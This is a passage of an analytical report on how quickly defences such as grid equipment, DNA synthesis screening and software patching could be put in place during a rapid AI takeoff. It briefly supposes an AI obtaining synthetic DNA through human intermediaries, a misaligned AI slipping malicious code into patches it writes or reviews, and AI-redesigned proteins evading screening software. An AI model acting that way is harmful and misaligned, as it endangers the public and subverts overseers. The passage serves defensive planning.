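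Electricity demand from data centres adds to the queue. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) estimated how much equipment the American grid will need by 2030 and how much copper, steel and other material will be available to make it. If demand grows quickly, the supply of transformers, converters and similar equipment falls about 28.5% short. Copper becomes the limit first, in 2027. In *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, Tuddenham (2026) puts the shortage of transformers alone at almost 15%. If demand grows only modestly, there is enough material for all the transformers. Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for factory capacity because manufacturers publish little about what their factories can produce, so their model could miss a shortage of machinery or skilled workers.

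Tuddenham reports that data centres could account for up to two thirds of the shortfall. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium, which might be a data centre company rather than a small utility. The building boom that supports faster AI progress could therefore also lengthen the wait for equipment that would help a society recover from an attack on its grid.

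More interchangeable designs would shorten the queue and make spares more useful, and RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* recommends both standardisation and strategic reserves. Progress on such designs has also been slow. In December 2024 the Department of Energy chose nine projects, with over $20 million in funding, to develop flexible and other new kinds of transformer. The award negotiations were still under way in April 2026, according to Pereira's presentation. That month a presidential determination described the country's capacity to produce grid equipment as "dangerously limited" (White House, 2026) and invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries it considers essential for defence. Federal money can help build factories, but they will still need machinery and staff.

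### Years of rules and years of manufacture

The table separates the time it took to get a binding rule from the time it takes to get the protection in place.

| Measure | From the warning to a binding rule | From there to working protection |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for solar storms, after Quebec in 1989 | 27 years to the first planning standard, 31 to the 2020 version | Up to 5 years after an assessment, if hardware is needed |
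| Winter protection for Texas power stations, after the 2011 freeze | More than 10 years | Weeks to months for simple measures |
| The same protection, after the 2021 freeze | 8 months | Under 2 months for the first measures |
| Replacing a large transformer | No rule needed | About 2 to 4 years |

Political will can shorten the time it takes to adopt rules. In Texas, that time fell from more than ten years to eight months, with the same technology and largely the same power stations. Manufacturing time is less flexible, since even a utility with unlimited money has to wait for a factory slot. For the timing condition, this means that better winter protection depends mainly on political persuasion, while spare transformers have to be ordered years before they are needed.

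The 31 years for solar storms are therefore a poor guide to how long the same work would take in an emergency. A regulator that already had the authority and a draft could issue the rule in weeks. But owners would still need time to assess their systems and install any necessary hardware.

### Fast adoptions

The Quebec and Texas cases are well known partly because protection came so late. People rarely investigate or write histories of defences that were installed on time, so averaging the famous cases would overstate the typical lag.

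Some defences have spread quickly. By April 2003, about 19 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, US airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors to thousands of aircraft. That required regulators to issue a rule and manufacturers to design and produce the doors. In 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Within about six weeks, federal regulators issued a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines.

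A defence can also spread without a disaster. At the end of 2015, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over an encrypted connection, and about four years later around 80% did. A non-profit service had begun to give away the digital certificates that websites need, and browser makers had started to warn users about unencrypted pages. On the logistic curve, going from 40% to 80% in four years means a *k* of about 0.45. Even at that speed, the whole climb from 10% to 90% takes almost ten years, because the four years cover only the middle of the curve.

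Shortages can also end sooner than people expect, so forecasts of adoption lags can be wrong, just as forecasts of takeoff can. In 2024 buyers waited two years for distribution transformers, and an industry report that year estimated that new factories would need three to five years to bring relief. By the second quarter of 2025 the wait was down to 30 weeks, according to a consultancy's estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

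These cases show that defences don't always take decades, but conditions were unusually good, so the slow ones may not have been able to move as fast. One door design fits hundreds of aircraft of the same model, whereas factories make large transformers almost one at a time. Regulators already had authority over airlines and medicines, while in 1989 no federal agency had authority over grid reliability. Those differences are a better guide than any average to how soon a particular measure could be ready.

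The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a measure that no one adopts has no completion date and is left out of any list of adoption lags. If the 2021 storm had missed Texas, the winter advice from 2011 might still be voluntary, and its lag would still be growing.

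## DNA synthesis screening: from voluntary guidance to a funding condition

DNA suppliers can screen their orders without waiting for manufacturing capacity. Screening software exists, some of it free, and the first companies adopted it in the early 2000s. Nearly all of the lag has come from deciding who must screen. The first American rule under which the government itself tests the screening will not take full effect until October 2027, and it applies only to people and institutions that receive federal research money.

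### What screening checks

Screening covers both the sequence and the buyer. The supplier then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes.

Recent standards largely agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. If an order includes a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, suppliers should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. The sequence alone doesn't show whether an order is legitimate, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order the same gene that an attacker would.

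*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (June 2026), a strategy paper from the American think tank IFP, argues for concentrating on this step. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, wrote it. With research partners, they compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. An order for it also gives some evidence of the buyer's intentions, unlike an order for pipettes. Long, accurate DNA is hard to make, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell it in gene lengths. About 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

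Price is no longer much of a barrier to making a virus. The material for a synthetic poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. The skill required is still a partial barrier. Sentinel Bio co-funded a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to AI. Language models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, although the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Newer models may help more, and IFP thinks later trials will probably find an effect.

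Screening does not close every route to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, points out that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarising a *Science* news story). IFP itself ranks live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint.

### Voluntary screening, 2002 to 2023

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built a working poliovirus from sequence data and commercially available short strands of DNA. The virus paralysed or killed mice. One of the scientists said they had meant the experiment as a warning. Researchers had produced poliovirus from DNA in 1981, but they had needed the virus's own RNA as a template. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the 2002 experiment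 changed the policy debate by showing that nobody needed to start from a live virus.

Companies acted before governments did. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the DNA supplier Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test a program that compared orders with the genomes of tightly regulated pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers screen every order, that governments license the equipment and that a clearinghouse look for related orders at different companies. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

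In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. That December a US federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards for screening and tying federal research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. The government adopted the funding recommendation in 2024.

In the meantime, the government chose voluntary guidelines. Officials reasoned that guidelines would be easier than a law to revise as the science changed and would not require a new regulatory body. But the government made little use of that flexibility, publishing the guidelines in 2010 and taking 13 years to revise them.

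The industry had its own dispute over the cost of screening. A group of German companies drafted a code that required human experts to examine the closest match for each order. This was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a prepared list. Critics thought this check was less effective, and the two companies withdrew it within months. On 19 November 2009 they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a shared protocol for screening sequences and customers.

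The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its voluntary guidance on 13 October 2010. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the guidance recommended a finer-grained comparison than the industry was using but considered only the closest match, while IGSC members had a person assess the whole list of matches. The revised version, the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), appeared exactly 13 years later and was still voluntary. It addressed users as well as suppliers and recommended expanding screening to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

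Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that after 15 years of the consortium, major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Screening had spread among willing suppliers, but many small suppliers had not adopted it.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI, on 29 April 2024. The framework made it a condition of federal life-science funding that recipients buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that screen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA.

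*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to compare sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with lists of controlled agents, and to check the legitimacy of customers whose orders matched. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and have ways to detect short orders that could be combined into something dangerous.

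Nobody had to verify that suppliers complied. A contract at Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, lets the laboratory rely on a supplier's own statement of compliance, which the supplier can post on its website. According to IFP, independent tests later showed that some suppliers who claimed to screen orders screened them poorly.

Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. His administration had already withdrawn the Biden order on AI that the framework was based on. The new order gave OSTP 90 days, until early August 2025, to revise the framework or replace it with something more enforceable. It was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, promised in its notice *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid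 Synthesis Screening* to provide an update once a new framework was available.

Suppliers then spent 15 months without knowing which rules would apply. Epstein and colleagues describe the funding requirements as revoked. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, from May 2026, still treats the framework as a condition on federal grants, but notes that suppliers had no enforceable duty to follow it. On 2 October 2026, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram expected the framework's second stage to begin on schedule on 13 October, although the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying it.

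The White House replaced the framework on 5 November, 23 days after that stage was due. It is unclear whether any funding agency enforced the stricter rules in between. The new policy keeps the 50-nucleotide threshold but brings it fully into force in October 2027, a year later than the 2024 timetable. Independent checks of suppliers have also been delayed. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), a set of recommendations from a research consortium, proposed that suppliers pass an outside assessment by 1 January 2026.

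### NSTM-6

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

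To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests both software and suppliers by trying to get past them. The software will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

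The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework regulated their sale. Under NSTM-6, a machine may run only jobs authorised by verified software, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the rule applies only to new machines, and the policy merely encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for those already in use, as 王方 reports. IFP says that few machines are installed so far, and considers it far easier to build controls into new ones than to retrofit thousands later.

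Enforcement works through the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators a reason to watch their laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to add a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

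The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, which would just fit within the 13-month takeoff that the growth law gave for *r* = 1.5. Most of the work would consist of tests, certificates and software. But earlier schedules in this field slipped, and NIST's duties depend on available funds. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the agency will get enough money for so much work in so little time, though he still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress.

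NSTM-6 doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although the 2025 order was meant to reach them. According to NTI, it includes only a hope that suppliers will apply the same screening to all orders. A later president can also revise NSTM-6 without Congress.

### Private buyers and other countries

A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening that mostly protects other people. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works at a company that sells synthetic DNA, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning business away, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order.

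Most of the cost of screening comes from checking customers, which involves looking up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that found these checks cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so on a customer's first order the human check would cost about 7% to 20% of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. A shared credential, which a researcher could earn once and use with every supplier, would save more. Cheaper checks weaken the commercial excuse for not screening, but they don't give an indifferent supplier a reason to start.

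Many of those who would pay for screening want a law requiring it. On 3 June 2026 an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, technologists and former White House officials among the letter's signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

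Congress has two bills before it. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a testing ground for biosecurity tools at NIST, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that such a law would help careful American companies, because suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

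Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. NTI wants a merged bill enacted early in the next Congress, with binding rules within a year of enactment. Even on that schedule, the rules for private buyers might not arrive until 2028.

Other governments are no further ahead. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets expectations without penalties, although IFP reports that the government has since named mandatory screening a priority. IFP also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would avoid £3.50 in pandemic losses for every £1 spent. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require everyone who sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with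 fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. They also report that a New Zealand bill with a screening mandate had stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

US funding rules still influence some foreign suppliers. IFP learned that at least one German company began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for US research grants. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and foreign companies that want to sell to those buyers have to meet American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think a requirement covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

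That figure counts orders, but a company with a tiny market share matters as much as a large one if it fills a dangerous order.

### How much coverage is enough

Screening can offer protection before every supplier does it, according to a model that IFP developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, a would-be attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. A supplier that catches an attempt may report it, and the police may then intervene. Moving from 10% to 20% coverage changes almost nothing, but protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%, and at 80% many attackers would be either deterred or caught. IFP hopes to reach 80% by 2030 and describes it as a target, not a sharp threshold.

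A simplified version helps to show what drives this result. Let *c* be coverage, *e* the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order, and *q* the chance that a caught buyer gives up or is arrested. If the buyer chooses suppliers at random and otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

(1 − *c*·*e*) / (1 − *c*·*e*·(1 − *q*)).

The table takes *e* = 0.9 and two illustrative values of *q*.

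| Coverage | Chance of success if half of the caught buyers stop | Chance of success if one in five stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 71% | 86% |
| 80% | 44% | 66% |
| 100% | 18% | 36% |

The gains grow with coverage, as in IFP's model, though more gradually. The consequences of a refusal matter almost as much as coverage. If a caught buyer faces none, *q* is zero and the formula makes the buyer certain to succeed at every level of coverage, because a buyer who keeps trying eventually finds a gap. Reporting and record-keeping are therefore as important as refusing orders.

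The table assumes that attackers choose suppliers at random, which is generous to screening. If an attacker at 80% coverage had an even chance of knowing a supplier that doesn't screen, the 44% in the table would rise to 72%. For this reason, IFP makes uncertainty about who screens one of its conditions for success and opposes public lists of suppliers that do. A funding condition reduces that uncertainty, since a university has to know which suppliers hold certificates before it can buy from them. A national mandate would preserve it better, because an attacker would have to assume that any supplier in the country might screen.

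IFP cites LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars, as evidence that partial coverage works. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. The comparison fits IFP's model poorly, because the model shows almost no benefit from DNA screening even at 20% coverage. Professional thieves steal many cars and risk getting caught each time, whereas someone who wants a pathogen may need only one successful purchase.

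IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so the estimates of how easily screening deters people rest on judgement. They may be least reliable for the takeover scenario, since the threat of punishment could deter only the people or companies that ordered DNA on an AI's behalf. Refusals would still delay the AI, and reports could alert the authorities.

Reaching the 80% target would also require screening outside the three largest jurisdictions. If every supplier of gene-length DNA in the United States and the EU screened, coverage from those two alone would be 36%, below the range where the model shows large gains. Adding all of China's suppliers would bring it to 69%. The rest of the 80% would have to come from voluntary screening or from laws in other countries, such as Japan, South Korea and India. A takeoff window that closed at the end of 2029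 would close before the 2030 target date.

The 200 companies make only gene-length DNA. IFP estimates that up to five times as many, perhaps 1,000, make the short strands called oligonucleotides. Screening these would involve more companies, and it is harder to tell whether a short strand is dangerous because it carries less information. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio later welcomed NSTM-6 but reported that new techniques for assembling genomes from short strands had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. Esvelt has a related worry, that NSTM-6 doesn't require suppliers to screen anything shorter than 50 nucleotides.

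### Fixing the software

Screening software has changed much faster than the law. In October 2025 a study in *Science* showed that AI could redesign some proteins so that screening programs missed them in computer tests. Companies that make the programs released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers had not shown that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and in laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins, similar changes did not reliably preserve the proteins' function.

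The vendors could act quickly because they only had to change a program that their customers already used. Such a fix doesn't help at suppliers that don't screen, and those that do screen have to install it. Tests of suppliers suggest that these are larger weaknesses than flaws in the software. A 2025 study concluded that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Specialists disputed its methods, but unpublished tests supported the general finding, according to IFP. IFP therefore ranks wider coverage above better software, since an attacker can avoid the software by buying from a supplier that doesn't screen.

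That ranking could change quickly. Five months after the strategy paper, Monrad and colleagues wrote that AI agents' growing abilities might leave many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They were willing to give synthesis screening a lower priority if it became less reliable than they had hoped. NSTM-6 requires a review at least every four years, which is slow by comparison. Between reviews, NIST can update its list of dangerous sequences and its tests of the software if it has the money and staff.

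## Vulnerability patching: a lag that recurs with every flaw

A DNA supplier has to adopt screening only once and then keep it current. A software patch fixes a single flaw, so the lag starts again whenever someone finds another. A large organisation goes through this many times a year, often with several patches under way at once.

The lag in patching comes from the work people do before a patch exists and after its release. Copying a finished patch costs almost nothing, so nobody waits three years for delivery, as they might for an electrical transformer.

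The condition *L* < *s* + *W* also applies differently to patching. Nobody can install a patch for a flaw that nobody has found, so defenders can't use a head start to install the patch itself. They can use it to search for flaws before attackers do and to set up ways of installing updates quickly. The time available for each patch then depends on how soon an attacker uses the flaw, and it can be much shorter than the takeoff window.

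### From discovery to installation

By May 2026, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting such flaws.

People had to do most of the work after the model found a flaw. Anthropic usually has a security firm reproduce the flaw to confirm it is real, judge how serious it is and report it privately to the software's maintainers, so that attackers don't learn of it. The maintainers then design a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and release a new version. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's programme for finding flaws in important software.

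The new version of wolfSSL protected a device only once it was installed there. Each manufacturer that had built the library into a product had to prepare its own update, and the owners then had to install it. Hospital and factory network owners usually test an update first and wait for a planned shutdown to install it.

People who find a flaw usually give the maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, or publish about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The 45 days give owners of affected systems time to install the patch before the details are public, but attackers can still work out what changed by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

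These periods are getting shorter. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and release full technical details 30 days after a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company reasons that other AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so secrecy no longer protects anyone for months. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

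### The unpatched share

Let *U*(*t*) be the share of affected machines still unpatched *t* days after a patch comes out. If owners patch at a steady rate, the share falls by half in every period of length *h*, the half-life:

*U*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Real owners differ, so a mixture describes them better. Suppose 80% of machines have a half-life of 10 days, and the other 20%, which are old, neglected or difficult to interrupt, have one of 300 days. Then

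*U*(*t*) = 0.8 · 2^(−*t*/10) + 0.2 · 2^(−*t*/300).

Owners patch half the machines in about two weeks. After 43 days 22% are still unpatched, and after a year about 9% are. By then nearly all the unpatched machines belong to the slow group. The table shows what happens if either group patches twice as fast.

| Case | Half patched | Open after 43 days | Open after a year | 90% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
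| Original example | 14 days | 22% | 9% | 300 days |
| Fast group twice as fast | 7 days | 18% | 9% | 300 days |
| Slow group twice as fast | 14 days | 20% | 4% | 150 days |

In the model, speeding up the fast group halves the typical patching time but does not shorten the long tail. The model also gives a rough idea of how many more machines Anthropic's shorter deadlines will leave exposed. When full details come out 45 days after a patch, 22% of machines are still unpatched, compared with 29% at 30 days.

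Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, persisted much longer. It became public in April 2014 together with a fix. The security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet at the time and found about 600,000 vulnerable systems. About 318,000 remained a month later, and 309,000 in late June. In January 2017 Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, counted nearly 200,000. Graham and Shodan used different methods, but their counts together suggest that the half-life had grown from about a month to about four years.

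Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging program Log4j that became public in December 2021, was hard to patch partly because developers had built Log4j into so many other products that owners often didn't know they had it. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer.

Because new flaws keep arriving, even a diligent owner often has some unpatched. With a half-life of *h*, a flaw stays open for about 1.44*h* on average. If ten serious flaws a year affect a machine, it has an average of 0.4 open at a time with a 10-day half-life, and about 12 with a 300-day half-life. These numbers rise in proportion to the rate of discovery. Several companies in Anthropic's programme said that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. If the number of patches also rose tenfold, the machine with the 10-day half-life would have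 four flaws open at a time, and its owner would have to cut the half-life to one day to get back to 0.4.

### How fast defenders patch and attackers strike

Organisations are getting slower at patching security flaws. Verizon's 2026 data breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. According to CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

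The growing number of flaws is a more likely explanation than AI. The median organisation had roughly 50% more of these critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. AI probably wasn't the cause, since Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out.

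If organisations never finished fixing three quarters of the flaws, the median time for all flaws can't be 43 days, so the figure presumably covers only completed fixes and leaves out the worst cases. Verizon also tracked the share of individual instances still open over time. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* gives this share as 60% to 70% after a week, even in the best-run programmes, and 35% after 28 days. The mixture model gives 69% and 30%, which is close to the observed pattern for the first month.

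Estimates of attackers' speed vary widely. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives an estimate from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values of that estimate. VulnCheck, which sells data on which flaws attackers use, published *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measures how soon flaws reach CISA's list.

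| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Mean time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |

Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers exploited many flaws before a patch existed, and each of those counts as a negative number of days. A few flaws that attackers kept secret for a long time can pull a mean below zero even if most exploitation comes after the patch.

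VulnCheck's median is much longer because it includes every flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in that half-year, however old the flaw was. Of the 495 flaws, 30% had been public for more than a year. Attackers still exploit old flaws because some machines go unpatched for a long time. Rapid7 uses CISA's list, which is far more selective. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against its own decoy servers, and only 12 of those were on CISA's list.

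Attackers exploited about 23% of VulnCheck's flaws on or before the day of publication and 39% within a month. The medians, Verizon's 43 days and VulnCheck's 80, hide these early attacks and make defenders look comfortably ahead. A new US directive gives federal agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws.

Evidence on whether attackers are speeding up is mixed. VulnCheck's median fell by a third, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. The number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45% in six months.

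### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview, so they could fix flaws in their software before other people had similar models. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent without outside review. As far as it knew, maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight of those it had reported. It may have missed some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them. The count also includes released fixes that users may not have installed.

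VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists less than a fifth of the candidates. The security expert Schneier had already complained in May, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims.

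Part of the backlog builds up before maintainers learn of the flaws. Anthropic calls human review the slowest step in getting flaws reported. At their average pace since April, the reviewers would need about two and a half years to get through the remaining candidates, even if the models found no more. That is more than twice as long as the 13-month takeoff in the growth-law example.

Maintainers are the next bottleneck. Many are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In May Anthropic expected many more patches to arrive soon because most of its reports were still within the 90-day deadline. By November some serious reports had passed that deadline without a published fix.

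Checking a report also takes skill, and automated judgements of severity have often been wrong. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its models' vulnerability reports directly to the open-source projects that sign up, bypassing the company's own reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company could not check findings as quickly as its models produced them. Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 of 97 serious findings in a test met the company's criteria for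 disclosure. But Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The service therefore moves much of the checking from paid reviewers to the maintainers.

Companies should be able to fix their own code faster, since they employ the developers and don't need an outside reporting process. The numbers only partly support this. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, and notes that the data came from only 33 organisations. One patch can fix several flaws,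 so the share of flaws fixed could be well above the 7% these numbers imply.

So far attackers don't seem to have gained much from flaws found with AI. In its half-year report, VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate of 1.4%. The comparison slightly understates how readily attackers exploit AI-found flaws. The overall rate divides all newly exploited flaws, including many old ones, by the number of newly published flaws, whereas most of the AI-found flaws were probably recent and attackers had had less time to use them. With only 14 cases, the difference could also be chance. VulnCheck expects that, for now, better models will help defenders more than attackers, though this may not hold in a takeover.

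### AI-written fixes and automatic updates

AI can both find flaws and write fixes for them. Anthropic includes a proposed patch in its reports where it can, and in three weeks companies used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The tool's users still have to review and approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

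Even if fixes were instant, most of the lag would remain. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, and installing the patch takes another 43 days by Verizon's figure, for a rough total of 57 days. If AI cut the time to produce the patch to one day, the total would still be 44 days. Anthropic has announced that it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the patches.

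Automatic updates shorten the installation stage. Browsers and phones already install most patches without waiting for their owners to decide. In the mixture model, moving half the slow machines into the fast group would cut the time to 90% coverage from 300 days to about 60. Speeding up the fast group would help far less.

But many machines are patched slowly because they are hard to update automatically. Some have no update system, some come from manufacturers that no longer support them, and others run equipment that can't stop without warning. Owners also have good reason to test updates before installing them. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

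An automatic update system is also a valuable target. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update of SolarWinds' network software, and about 18,000 customers had installed it. A misaligned AI that wrote or reviewed patches could do the same. Dropping human review would speed up patching but also make this kind of attack easier.

Patches can't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and an AI that is better at finding flaws than the defenders' models would probably find many of these. Anthropic's update recommends stricter default settings and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), which don't depend on any particular patch. Defenders can also reduce the number of unknown flaws by finding and fixing them one at a time or by rewriting software in languages that rule out whole classes of flaw.

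## Memory-safe languages: replacing an installed base of code

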